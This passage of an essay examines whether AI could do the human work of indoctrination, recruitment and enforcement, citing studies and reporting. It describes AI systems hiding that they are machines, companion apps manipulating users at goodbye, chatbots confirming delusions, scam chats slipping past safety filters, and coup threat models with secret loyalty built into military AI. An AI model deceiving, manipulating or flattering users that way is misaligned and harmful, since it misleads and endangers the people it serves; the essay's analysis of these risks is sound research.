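Indoctrination by AI requires people to pay attention as well as attend. An app can record that someone opened an article, but that person may have put the phone down to make dinner. A conversation is harder to fake because it requires answers, though they can be as evasive as Hu Wei-han's reports at the revolutionary college. AI lowers the cost of instruction, but a student today could also have another chatbot write the answers, or an entire self-criticism, for almost nothing. It is unclear how often people in compulsory study do this.

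People who have a reason to take part other than interest may stop engaging. Of the 102 people who typed a first message after seeing the advertisement that offered $1, 29 never typed a second. A cellmate would have noticed such silence, but in a study app someone or something has to check what each person wrote. Catching a student who copies from another chatbot requires watching the student as well. Making attention compulsory may therefore bring back some of the surveillance work that isn't needed when attention is voluntary.

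Nobody has tested how well an AI persuades people who have no choice about talking to it. The participants in the experiments had agreed to talk and could stop. Psychologists who study reactance have found that people often resist when they feel that someone is threatening their freedom to hold an opinion, which would make a compulsory conversation less effective than a voluntary one. But Chinese high-school students had no choice about their Politics lessons, and the new textbooks still shifted the views of some of them. A persuasive AI tutor may make the most difference to children, since schools already have their attention but cannot give each of them a human tutor.

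### Influence through the answers themselves

A government can also reach people who never agreed to listen to it, by influencing the answers that ordinary chatbots give. Language models learn from large amounts of web text, some of it propaganda. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces Chinese state media from the web into the models.

UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say by Shaping the Web* reports that a large public collection of text used to train AI models contained more than 3.1 million Chinese-language documents that shared substantial phrasing with state-coordinated media. These made up about 1.64% of the Chinese text, over forty times the share that matched Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned Chinese political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 23%. Only about 12%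 of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. Other sites had copied the rest, so a developer who blocked only official sites would miss most of them.

The researchers then tested whether such text changes what a model writes by further training a small open model on scripted news from Chinese state media. Its answers were more favourable than the unmodified model's nearly 80% of the time. Other Chinese media had less effect, and general Chinese text from the web had much less.

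Commercial models are harder to test because their makers do not publish the training data, so Waight and colleagues asked the same model the same question in two languages. When the question was about Chinese politics, human judges rated the answer to the Chinese version as more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. The language made no difference on other subjects. In a comparison of 37 countries, models also described governments with tighter control of the media more favourably in the country's own language than in English. This result is only a correlation, but it is what one would expect if the Chinese findings hold elsewhere.

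The stealth chatbot failed because it had to steer conversations about subjects such as holiday plans towards politics. This kind of influence avoids that problem, because the user has asked about politics and wants an answer. It also takes almost no extra labour, since the state wrote the articles for its newspapers anyway. Margaret Roberts, one of the researchers, does not think that the governments were aiming at chatbots or that AI companies were trying to please them, but she expects the findings to give powerful institutions a reason to plan what they publish with chatbots in mind.

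Some people may already be listening to an AI that is trying to change their minds. Many chatbots search the web before they answer, and an opinion piece on CyberScoop argues that authoritarian states are adapting their propaganda for AI tools while many of America's most credible news sites block those tools. If so, chatbots would cite state media to users even if none of it had been in the training data.

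The experiments measured what models write and did not test whether it persuades readers. The readers most exposed to the bias are those who ask in the language of a country where the state controls the media. Many of them live there and get the same message from television and newspapers. For them, the chatbot's main effect may be the loss of a source that could have contradicted state-controlled media. The bias also reaches other readers, but less strongly. Zuckerman notes in *How AI learned to love the Chinese Communist Party* that it spilled over into answers in Japanese and Korean, which share some written characters with Chinese, and to some extent into English.

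## Can AI win the trust that human recruiters won?

People will often answer a friend's message when they would ignore a stranger's. AI can become something like a friend within a week of chatting, at least if it pretends to be human. It is much less clear that AI can give people a group to belong to.

Recruiters supplied four things besides argument: friendship, daily attention, a group to join and the threat of losing friends by leaving it. They usually offered friendship before they said much about doctrine, and kept it up with daily attention. Once most of a newcomer's friends were in the group, the threat of losing them could hold someone who had begun to doubt. Friendship and daily attention took up many of the recruiters' hours, so using AI for them could save a lot of human labour.

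### Friendship as a business

Criminal gangs in South-East Asia already befriend people on an industrial scale. In a romance-baiting scam, a scammer spends weeks or months becoming someone's friend or lover by text, then talks them into a fake investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 insiders, most of them low-level workers whom traffickers had brought to the gangs' compounds. These workers followed detailed scripts. They asked early on about a target's job, family and daily schedule, and dropped anyone who seemed too poor or too sceptical.

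In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff spent their time finding targets and winning their trust. The other 13%, about 39 people, managed the operation, took the victims' money and laundered it. If AI did all the chatting, 300 people in those senior jobs could run nearly eight such divisions, provided they could find enough victims.

The gangs had not automated whole scams by 2025. All 34 insiders whom the researchers asked about AI from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, mainly to translate messages, adjust their tone and draft replies, but nobody described a scam that AI ran from start to finish. The main obstacle was that forced labour still cost less than paying for a model. Insiders also thought the final request for money was too important to leave to AI.

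Gressel and colleagues then tested the friendship stage in a small experiment. They told volunteers they would get to know two people over WhatsApp, spending at least fifteen minutes a day with each for a week. One partner was a person with six hours' training in the scammers' methods. The other was an AI running mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Extra software made the AI seem human by splitting long messages, adding typing errors, delaying replies and taking it offline at night. The software could also send a friendly message to restart a conversation that had gone quiet.

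The 22 people who finished the week trusted the AI significantly more than the human, and sent it 70 to 80% of their messages. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app, and 46% did so for the AI, compared with 18% for the human. Some participants briefly suspected that they were talking to a machine, but nearly all of them convinced themselves that they weren't, and one wrote afterwards that they couldn't believe their "new friend wasn't real."

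With so few participants, the gap in installations is only about six people. The AI also recommended a productivity tool while the human partners recommended a puzzle game, so some participants may just have preferred the tool. And the human partners lacked a real scammer's experience and fear of punishment for missing a quota. The experiment is better evidence that an AI can keep up a friendship for a week than that it outdoes a professional scammer.

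Such a test may need to last at least about a week. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) cites research suggesting that a relationship with a chatbot takes roughly a week of regular contact to form. Cult recruiters and prison cellmates had months or years to build relationships.

### Confiding in a partner

People tend to feel close to someone who confides in them, and a language model can write endless personal disclosures. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) had 492 students in Germany swap written answers to a series of questions with an unseen partner for about fifteen minutes. The partner's answers came either from other students or from PaLM 2, an older Google model, writing as characters it had made up.

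When the questions were personal and the students believed their partner was human, they felt closer to the AI than to real students. The AI scored 4.48 on a nine-step scale of closeness, and the real students scored 3.85. In small talk, the difference was not statistically significant. The AI's characters wrote more about themselves, their feelings and other people, and students felt closer to partners who did so.

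The researchers had collected all the partners' answers beforehand, so nobody was responding to what the students wrote, but the students still felt closer to their partners. This suggests that the first stage of a friendship doesn't take much skill. An AI can also invent a suitable life story for each target, while a human recruiter has only his own to share unless he lies.

### Attention every day

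The best evidence on longer contact comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They made five versions of one model, ranging from cold and formal to very warm, by adjusting its internal workings rather than its instructions. The warmer versions joked, expressed feelings, claimed to have had experiences and showed interest in the user. The researchers randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version, which they talked to for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. All of them knew they were talking to an AI. Half discussed emotional and personal matters, and the rest discussed politics.

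People grew more attached to the warmer versions even as they enjoyed them less. After the first conversation, they rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but the gap had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth. Over the month, people with a warm version felt 10 points better understood than those with a cold one, and were 6 points sadder when conversations ended. People became most attached to the moderately warm version, and the warmest seems to have put some people off.

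Kirk and colleagues found that 23% of participants came to want the AI more but like it less, a pattern they associate with dependency. Emotional conversations with a warm AI led one more person in every eleven to show this pattern than political conversations with a cold one.

These effects are real but fairly small. Six points of sadness is far less than the devotion that leads someone to give up a job and move into a communal house. The 2026 paper *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* also cites a three-week trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

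Familiarity alone does not seem to make an AI persuasive. Velez and colleagues tested a stealth chatbot that changed few minds, even after people had spent four weeks getting used to it. But nobody has yet combined a warm AI companion with sustained argument for a doctrine.

AI does at least clearly save labour. Talking to 2,028 people for up to ten minutes a day over twenty days would take as much as 6,760 hours, or more than three years of full-time work for one person.

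### The threat of losing a friend

AI companions can already make people reluctant to leave. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes an audit which found that five of six major companion apps used emotional manipulation when users said goodbye. Some appealed to guilt, and others hinted at what the user would miss. These tactics made people stay longer.

In the four-week trial, sadness at the end of conversations rose most in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the AI. Kirk and colleagues also let participants spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. Their odds of doing so were about twice those of people who had talked to the AI only once, though the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two groups.

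A movement's threat to abandon someone is stronger than a chatbot's because its members can actually isolate that person. A convert whose spouse, housemates and employer all belong to the group may lose all of them at once. Someone who loses a chatbot can start talking to another the same evening, although the new one will not remember their history and may not feel like the same friend.

An AI friend could also threaten to reveal what it has learned. Participants in the trial felt comfortable telling the AI personal information, with an average comfort score of 68 out of 100. The revolutionary college in China used what students had confided early on against them. A chatbot's operator would have such confidences in writing and could search them.

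### False beliefs that nobody planned

Some people have come to believe very strange things while talking to chatbots, although nobody was trying to recruit them. The largest study of this, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), covers 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. Another Claude model rated each conversation for how far it could distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The rating for beliefs was severe if, for example, the chatbot had confirmed a delusion. The model then looked for signs that the harm had occurred, such as a user announcing a new belief and acting on it, or regretting a message the chatbot had written.

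| What the chatbot might distort | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

The rate for actions is slightly higher in the last column because that column also includes conversations with moderate potential. About 7,200 conversations had moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, and roughly one in ten of those contained signs that the user had adopted a false belief.

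In some of the severe cases, users described ordinary events, such as a technical glitch, as proof that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. In others, users said they were prophets or gods. The chatbot replied with words like "CONFIRMED", and the user came back with a more elaborate version of the belief. The chatbot seldom invented the false belief itself. Anthropic emphasises in its summary that users actively sought these answers and that Claude did not push them in any particular direction.

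A chatbot that agrees with everyone is very different from a recruiter. It pushes each user further in their own direction, so a thousand users might end up with a thousand unrelated beliefs, while an indoctrinator needs them all to believe the same thing. In the experiments on conspiracy theories, models did promote a belief when instructed to, but only in a single conversation.

Users who adopted false beliefs generally did not regret it and kept rating their conversations favourably, whereas people who had acted on the chatbot's advice in other ways often complained. A company that trains its models on users' immediate approval could therefore make this problem worse without intending to. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion became more common in users' feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues could not tell why. The mix of people who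 gave feedback may have changed.

The rates are per conversation and are hard to convert into rates per person. Someone who talks to a chatbot five times a day has about 1,800 conversations a year. A rate of one conversation in 2,100 could mean that many people had one bad experience each, or that far fewer people returned repeatedly to the same delusion. The study also relied on single transcripts, so it could not show what users believed before the conversation or a month later.

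The New Republic's *How AI Chatbots Are Supercharging Digital Radicalization* describes a lawsuit by the family of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old man from Florida who killed himself in 2025. The family alleges that Google's chatbot, Gemini, told him it was conscious and in love with him, and convinced him that federal agents were watching him. They say it then sent him to Miami's airport to destroy a truck, which never appeared, and later encouraged his suicide. Google said the conversations were part of a lengthy role-play and that its models were not perfect.

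Small communities have also formed around such beliefs. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, Adele Lopez described people who thought they had awakened a conscious being inside a chatbot. They published its manifestos, often full of talk about spirals and recursion, and met people on Reddit and Discord who had had similar experiences. Many were already interested in mysticism.

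Cases like these cannot show how often chatbots cause delusions. They become public because something dramatic happened, and a lawsuit gives only one side's account. Some of these people would have become ill anyway. Suppose one adult in 5,000 develops a psychotic illness each year for reasons unrelated to AI. Among a billion chatbot users, that would be 200,000 people a year, and many of them would tell a chatbot about their delusions. To find out whether chatbots add to that number, researchers would have to follow heavy and light users who are otherwise similar.

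### When people know it is a machine

People say they dislike the idea of AI doing a recruiter's job. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch asked 1,800 people in each of the United States and Britain to imagine that a political campaign they disagreed with wanted to talk to them about an issue they cared about. Some read that a human would contact them, and others that an AI chatbot would. Those who read about the chatbot rated the contact as less acceptable, by 0.58 points on a seven-point scale in the United States and 0.55 in Britain, and had a worse opinion of the organisation behind it.

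But they were just as willing to take part. The difference between AI and human contact was 0.02 points in one country and 0.03 in the other, which is effectively zero. In Britain, people who usually avoided political conversations were relatively more open to the AI, perhaps because disagreeing with a machine is less awkward.

People also rated the campaign as a greater threat to their freedom, by about 0.8 points, when told that it aimed to persuade rather than inform them. Replacing the human with an AI raised that rating by only 0.2 to 0.3 points. A recruiter might therefore gain more by hiding the aim of a conversation than by hiding that an AI is conducting it. But the study measured reactions to a description, and very few people have accepted real invitations to talk to a chatbot.

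Disapproval does not necessarily make an argument less effective. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed about 1,600 Americans an AI-written message about a policy. They told some that an AI had written it, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing. The messages moved opinions by nearly 10 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference, even though almost everyone believed the labels.

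The two results are compatible, because people can object to a practice and still find the argument good. Friendship may depend more on who is speaking. In Kleinert and colleagues' experiment, the German students felt somewhat less close to a partner they thought was an AI and wrote it shorter answers, though closeness still grew during the conversation.

A similar split appears when people want sympathy. In four studies described on Michael Inzlicht's website, people chose to hear from a human rather than ChatGPT 57 to 62% of the time, but rated ChatGPT's replies as more empathetic. They still chose ChatGPT about four times in ten, which is often enough for a recruiter with unlimited time to find plenty of willing listeners.

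Many recruiters would lie about using AI. Gressel and colleagues told models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to keep up a human persona, then repeatedly asked each one whether it was an AI. None ever disclosed that it was. Those models date from 2024 and 2025, and companies may have tightened their rules since, but anyone running an open model can ignore such rules.

### Recruiting for extremist groups

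Islamic State, the jihadist group that seized much of Iraq and Syria in 2014, recruited some of its foreign supporters through long online friendships. In *Tailored Online Interventions* (2015), the extremism researcher J. M. Berger described small teams of supporters who lavished attention on individual prospects. The teams surrounded a prospect with friendly accounts, encouraged the prospect to withdraw from outsiders, moved the conversation to private messages and then looked for something the prospect might be willing to do.

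Human recruiters could spend a very long time winning one person's trust. Rukmini Callimachi of the *New York Times* reported in 2015 on a lonely young woman in rural Washington state, whom she called Alex. Several dozen accounts together spent thousands of hours talking to her over more than six months, and one contact sent her gifts by post. Even 2,000 hours would be a year of full-time work for one person, yet Alex never travelled to join the group.

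An extremist group can accept a very low success rate because one attacker can do enormous damage. Its problem is finding enough supporters with the time and patience to talk to prospects, most of whom will never do anything. Chatbots, unlike human recruiters, can work continuously on several platforms, according to an analysis quoted in ADF Magazine (2026).

How much extremists use AI in this way is uncertain. According to Global Issues' *Terrorist propaganda is outpacing global efforts to stop it, UN report finds* (2026), a September 2026 report by the UN Security Council's counter-terrorism secretariat describes propaganda as part of every stage of terrorist groups' work. It also warns that these groups increasingly target children through games and online communities. The secretariat's head, Natalia Gherman, told the Council that AI was adding speed, scale and precision, according to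 Xinhua's *Terrorism becomes more fragmented and diffuse* (2026).

Neither account gives the number of people an AI has recruited. Colin Clarke of the Soufan Center, a security research group, told Rudaw that Islamic State's use of AI was still "in its nascent stages", though he expected the group to adapt. Using AI to make a video is very different from having an AI talk to a potential recruit for six months without human help.

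The friendly part of such recruitment would be hard to detect. Gressel and colleagues ran 250 simulated romance-baiting conversations through safety filters from OpenAI, Google and Meta. The filters flagged some, but always for the wrong reason. For example, one flagged a joke about awkwardness as harassment. Each message was harmless on its own. A recruiter for a violent group would eventually have to mention the cause, which would give a filter more to detect, but by then the prospect may have moved to an encrypted app.

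### Can AI accounts stand in for a group?

People are influenced by others who seem to be changing their minds, to some extent even when those others are machines. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki, 2025), participants had a text conversation with two AI agents. One argued for a position, and the other eventually agreed or refused. Participants changed their attitudes more when the second agent agreed, especially if they had chatted with it beforehand, and less when it refused.

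The second agent resembles the half-reformed cellmate in a Chinese prison. An operator could surround one person with nine such agents, each expressing its own doubts and then appearing to convert in its own way. None of them would secretly turn against the organisers, as Hu Wei-han did at the revolutionary college.

However, this would replace labour that movements often got for free. In a human study group of ten, every member helps to put pressure on the other nine, so one set of conversations works on ten people, while a group of one person and nine chatbots works on only one. Computing is cheap enough that this matters little, but the organiser also loses nine members who could recruit their friends, give money and turn up when the movement needs them, none of which chatbots can do in person.

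Imitation friends may be enough to convince a discontented citizen that everyone else supports the government, since he does not have to feel close to any of them. They may also be enough to get someone to do a single thing, such as send money to a scammer, because the illusion only has to last until the victim pays.

Belonging to a movement usually involves more than exchanging messages. A group that exists only on a phone cannot take a newcomer into a communal house, cook for them or find them a job, and most people will eventually want to meet their friends. If one account turns out to be fake, they will probably start to doubt the rest. The people in Lopez's post already had a chatbot's constant attention and still looked for other humans who shared their beliefs.

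This makes a division of labour more likely than a wholly artificial group. AI could find lonely or curious people, befriend them and pass the most promising to human members, much as scam workers hand over victims who are ready to invest. Each lasting member from the Unification Church's London workshops took about 800 hours of human company, because only one guest in twenty-five stayed. Suppose an AI had got to know the guests first and sent only those likely to stay, so that one in five did. Each lasting member would then have taken 160 hours, and the church could have gained five times as many members for the same work, if that many people in London had wanted to join.

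## Can confinement and enforcement be done without people?

Machines cannot yet run a prison without guards, but a government can already use people's phones to restrict where they go and what they read, with very few staff. The need for guards matters because the most intensive methods of indoctrination depended on confining people and punishing refusal. Charles Vincent's captors could chain him for denying everything and have his cellmates argue with him for three years. Guests at the Unification Church's workshops, by contrast, could go home, and someone talking to an AI friend can close the app.

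### What it takes to hold someone

Someone has to arrest prisoners, guard the doors at all hours, search cells and visitors, bring food, and punish anyone who refuses to take part. Staff also have to keep out relatives, letters and news, because prisoners who regularly hear from home can believe their families instead of their captors.

An arrest can take months of work when the target is outside the state's territory. DW describes how the Stasi captured Heinz Brandt, a former employee of East Germany's ruling party, in West Berlin. In October 1960 a colleague took him to a bar, where he met a young woman, Eva Walter. Both she and the colleague were informants. Within eighteen months the Stasi had drugged him and taken him back to East Berlin.

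Guarding goes on for much longer. Staffing one post around the clock takes 4.2 full-time people, so a prison with one guard on duty for every twenty prisoners needs about 21 guards per 100 prisoners. A million prisoners would need 210,000 guards. A large state can staff that, since it is about a tenth of the number of uniformed police in China.

Cheaper guards would let a state hold more people on the same budget. Suppose guards account for 40% of the cost of a prison place. If they became free, the budget would pay for 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.67, times as many places. The regime in the invented example at the start would have 10,000 places instead of 6,000, and at the same success rate it would convert 1,000 people a year instead of 600.

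### Helpers who can refuse

A much older argument concerns the guards' obedience rather than their wages. In *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude*, written in the early 1550s, the French writer Étienne de La Boétie asked how one man could rule millions. He thought that guards did not protect a tyrant, since more Roman emperors had been killed by their own archers than saved by their guards. In his view, a tyrant depends on five or six accomplices, who have six hundred people profiting under them. Those six hundred keep six thousand more in government posts, and below them millions hold on to the system for some small advantage.

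La Boétie added that favourites had killed most earlier dictators. A ruler therefore has two reasons to want mechanical guards. They would not refuse his orders, and they would not murder him for their own ends.

Two centuries later the Scottish philosopher David Hume wrote in *Of the First Principles of Government* that force is always on the side of the governed. An emperor might drive his unarmed subjects "like brute beasts", but he had to lead his own guards "like men, by their opinion". Hume used "opinion" mainly for the beliefs that a government is useful and that it has a right to rule. If he was right, a regime needs only outward compliance from most people, but it has to win over its enforcers.

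In *On Violence*, the political theorist Hannah Arendt (1969) defined power as a group's ability to act together, which requires numbers, whereas violence requires only weapons. A government always has better weapons than its people, but this helps only while soldiers and police are willing to use them. During the Hungarian revolution of 1956, some of those weapons changed hands within hours. Arendt argued that even a totalitarian ruler needs secret police and informers. She thought only robot soldiers could end this dependence, because they might allow "one man with a push button" to destroy anyone he liked.

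Arendt's *Reflections on Violence* (1969), an earlier version of the essay, quotes a forecast that robots would replace human soldiers "within a very few years". More than half a century later, armies still consist mostly of people.

Arendt also held that violence can destroy power but never create it. People obey a gun instantly, but they may stop once it is gone. A robot army would thus extend outward compliance. It would help change what people believe only by holding them in place while a person or machine argued with them.

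### Leipzig, October 1989

Despite the Stasi's informants and files, East Germany's enforcers stood by in the autumn of 1989 while protests grew beyond control. The Leipzig protests began with Monday evening prayers for peace. According to The Independent, attendance grew from about 600 in late 1988 to 4,000 in September 1989, and police beat people and locked them in makeshift camps.

The police were still following orders a week before the decisive march. On 2 October, when up to 20,000 people marched, the Leipzig police brought helmets, shields, batons and dogs for the first time, according to Runde Ecke Leipzig's *October 2, 1989*. The *Los Angeles Times* report *70,000 Join Protests in E. Germany* (1989) describes police with clubs breaking up a demonstration at a church in East Berlin on the night of 8 October.

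The authorities prepared for something worse on 9 October. *9 October in Leipzig* recounts that three days earlier, a Leipzig newspaper had printed a letter from a militia commander making clear that his men were ready to use violence. Rappler (2014) reported that the army brought tanks and water cannon, and that hospitals stocked blood and cancelled leave. The Stasi expected 30,000 protesters, but at least 70,000 came. Even with its huge network of informants, it had badly underestimated how many people were ready to march.

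On October 9, 1989, some 8,000 members of the security forces waited in Leipzig for a crowd of protesters that outnumbered them by almost nine to one. Runde Ecke Leipzig's *October 9, 1989* says that civil rights activists had handed out 30,000 leaflets asking both sides to avoid violence. The city's police chief suggested a retreat, and Erich Honecker, East Germany's leader, could not be reached in Berlin. The forces withdrew, the crowd marched past the local Stasi headquarters, and West German television spread the news. The Berlin Wall opened a month later.

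The evidence doesn't quite show that the forces in Leipzig refused en masse to shoot. Schneider's *The Triumph of Nonviolence in Leipzig*, a witness's account, says it was unclear whether there was a special order to shoot. DW's *The peaceful protest that brought down East Germany* says the leadership never ordered the forces to act. Egon Krenz, who soon replaced Honecker, later said he had given the order not to intervene. The decision seems to have fallen to a few local officials, none of whom wanted to be responsible for a massacre.

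Eight thousand robots waiting for an order from Berlin would also have stood still. But if Honecker could have commanded them directly, he would not have needed the police chief's cooperation, and if his government had had 70,000 cheap robots, it would not have been outnumbered.

The state was apparently still preparing for mass detention after the march. In 1990, investigators told the East German parliament that they had material from several districts on "isolation camps", including a document dated 30 October 1989 (Volkskammer, 1990). The speaker told the deputies that some of them might have ended up in such a camp. Such a plan also needed people willing to make the arrests.

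### Drone armies and coups

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei expects AI to free autocracies from their dependence on human enforcers, who "often have limits in how inhumane they are willing to be". His most extreme example is a swarm of millions or billions of armed drones that could defeat any army and follow every citizen around. He fears that a handful of people could run such a force without anyone else's cooperation. He also worries that democratic governments could get around the safeguards against using their armies at home, because AI tools take so few people to operate.

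*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) describes how a small group could use AI to seize a state. It notes that people have often restrained leaders by refusing to cooperate. Soldiers have refused to assist in coups, and in 1973 Nixon's attorney general and deputy attorney general left office rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating the president.

They describe three ways AI could weaken this restraint. A leader could openly insist that military AI obey him. The head of an AI company could secretly build loyalty to himself into systems that the army later buys. Or a few people could keep the best AI for themselves and use it to design weapons, plan a takeover or hack into military systems. None of these people would need to control the whole army, because a few battalions have been enough for past coups when other forces stayed out. A leader who needed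 human supporters to win could replace them with machines afterwards.

All three routes require AI far more capable than anything that existed in early 2025, and the first two also require armies or governments to deploy it widely. AI has advanced a great deal since then, but a takeover by robot soldiers would still require building the robots.

Engineers can also design machines to refuse orders. Davidson and his co-authors recommend training military AI to reject illegal orders, dividing control of it among many officers, buying from several suppliers and fitting off-switches that do not depend on the AI's own judgement. A robot trained this way might refuse an illegal order more reliably than a frightened conscript would. But a dictator writes the laws and can choose how to train the robots, so these safeguards are most useful in countries that still have independent courts and legislatures.

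Even a ruler with a robot army would need people to make the chips, repair the machines and update the software. The six thousand helpers La Boétie described might shrink to a few hundred technicians. Each would be harder to replace, and one saboteur could disable many machines at once. But technicians work far from the violence, so they may find it easier to keep obeying than a policeman who can see the people he is about to shoot.

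### Wages and obedience

AI could make guards cheaper without making them more obedient, or more obedient without making them cheaper.

| Type of force | Cost | Who could refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Human guards | High | Every guard |
| Fewer human guards, helped by AI cameras | Lower | Every remaining guard |
| A small, expensive robot unit | High | Its commanders and technicians |
| A large force of cheap robots | Low | Its commanders and technicians |
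| Cheap robots trained to reject illegal orders | Low | The robots too, as far as their training allows |

If cameras let each guard on duty watch forty prisoners instead of twenty, a million prisoners would need 105,000 guards instead of 210,000. The state would save half the wages, but the remaining guards could still open the gates. Replacing 8,000 riot police with machines would save much less money, but the government would no longer depend on 8,000 people being willing to fire.

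The cost of enforcers matters every day, while the risk that they will refuse orders matters mainly in a crisis, when a regime asks them to do something much worse than usual. A government that wants to put more people through years of study and confession would therefore gain most from cheap guards, while one that fears collapsing as East Germany's did would gain most from guards who obey.

### Robots and drones today

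So far, prison robots seem to be used more for surveillance than for physically controlling prisoners. In 2011, South Korean researchers announced a trial of three robots at a prison in Pohang. The robots would patrol, look for unusual behaviour and alert human staff, who would deal with any violence. Guards also have to search people, carry the sick and break up fights without killing anyone, all of which are much harder to automate than watching a corridor.

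Forethought's report cites an estimate that running a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour and that mass production could bring this below $1. Whether robots would be cheaper than guards depends on wages. If a guard costs $10,000 a year, the 4.2 guards needed to staff one post around the clock cost $42,000. A robot working all 8,760 hours of the year would cost $158,000 at $18 an hour, and less than $9,000 at $1. It would be cheaper than the guards below about $4.80 an hour, if it could do the job. The report says that robots need significant technical progress before they can match people at every physical task.

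Drones are further along, though Amodei wrote in January 2026 that those in Ukraine were not yet fully autonomous. In July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade said it had captured Russian soldiers using only drones and ground robots. People controlled the machines remotely, and Ukrainian troops took charge of the prisoners once they reached Ukrainian lines. The threat of death can make someone surrender to a drone, but converting prisoners requires keeping them alive, and holding someone in a cell for three years is harder to automate than killing.

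Following every citizen would be expensive even with cheap drones. If a $500 drone flies for half an hour and then charges for an hour, following one person takes three drones. China would need 4.2 billion drones for its 1.4 billion people, costing $2.1 trillion, about eleven times what it reportedly spent on domestic security in 2019. Following only the 7.3 to 12.7 million people on its watch lists would take 22 to 38 million drones and cost $11 to $19 billion. China could afford that, but not a team of five people for each target. The drones would still lose anyone who went indoors.

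### Two replies from scholars of China

In *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, Truex put Amodei's argument to Molly Roberts and Jennifer Pan, political scientists who study Chinese censorship and propaganda. Both took part in research on AI and propaganda described earlier.

Roberts accepts much of the argument about labour. She says that before AI, the difficulty of recruiting, training and monitoring people limited what governments could watch. Machines could also ease the principal-agent problem, in which the people carrying out a task have different aims from those who ordered it. But she expects citizens to find ways around new surveillance, which gives the government a reason to watch more closely. At some point, people may turn against it.

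Pan points out that China had pervasive cameras and detained people preventively before generative AI existed. Chinese officials will tolerate many wrongful detentions to avoid missing one real opponent. A more accurate system would not necessarily change that, since an official who fears blame can still order arrests on weak suspicion. In this case the officials make repression harsher, so replacing them might make it milder.

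Milder repression could also last longer. Pan thinks the protests against China's Covid restrictions in 2022 grew because lockdowns disrupted daily life for much of the population. She doubts there would be a similar backlash if surveillance harmed only a few people and most others credited it with reducing street crime. Roberts likewise says greater accuracy could strengthen the system by causing less anger.

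Some governments that replaced soldiers with AI would also depend on foreign suppliers, who could refuse to cooperate as soldiers once could. Pan notes that a state which relies on Chinese or American models could lose access to them if Beijing or the company concerned cut it off. Roberts adds that citizens might use AI for work that once needed an organisation, such as searching government documents for evidence of corruption.

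These replies are strongest on surveillance and information. Neither scholar directly addresses an army of drones, and being able to evade cameras would not help a population much against one.

### Control through the phone

A government can partly confine people without putting them in a cell. In June 2022, depositors who could not withdraw their savings from several rural banks tried to travel to the Chinese city of Zhengzhou to protest. The health app that China used to control Covid turned red on many of their phones, which barred them from public transport and most buildings. An official inquiry found that local officials had given red codes to more than 1,300 depositors, and five officials were disciplined.

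Changing the codes took very little work, but they were effective only because staff at stations and doorways were already checking everyone's phone. The codes also did not stop the protests. Hundreds of depositors gathered in Zhengzhou the following month, and men in plain clothes dragged them away.

Other restrictions need even fewer people. Chinese courts can bar people who ignore their judgments from buying plane and high-speed train tickets, and the booking system then blocks the sale. During the truckers' protests of 2022, the Canadian government had banks freeze some participants' accounts. Such measures work best where people depend on one identity number, a few payment systems and a phone, and someone with cash and a car can get around many of them.

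Filtering information takes little labour too. China blocks ChatGPT and requires the models on its domestic market to censor what they write. Pan told Truex that she once asked DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, about visiting a section of the Great Wall. When Mao Zedong came up, the whole conversation disappeared, including the ticket prices she wanted. Roberts compares today's few leading models to television before cable, when a small number of channels were easy to control. But many Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and modify them, so people with some technical skill can remove part of the censorship.

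Together, these tools reproduce some of what Lifton called milieu control.

| Part of a person's surroundings | What control through a phone can do | What a prison cell added |
|---|---|---|
| News and reading | Block or rewrite much of it | Almost no other source |
| Contact with other people | Delete messages and prevent some journeys | Company chosen by the authorities |
| What the person says | Record it and punish it later | Cellmates who demanded an opinion all day |
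| Freedom to leave | Refuse tickets and payments | A locked door |

Phones are much better suited to isolating people than to making them take part in indoctrination. Arendt thought that terror depends almost entirely on isolating people from one another, and a system that deletes messages and cancels journeys could do that to selected people at little cost. A government could also require a daily conversation with a chatbot before a person may buy a train ticket, but the person could give evasive answers, put the phone away and spend the evening with family and friends who might think the exercise absurd. Vincent, by contrast, spent his evenings with eight men who had to report on him in the morning.
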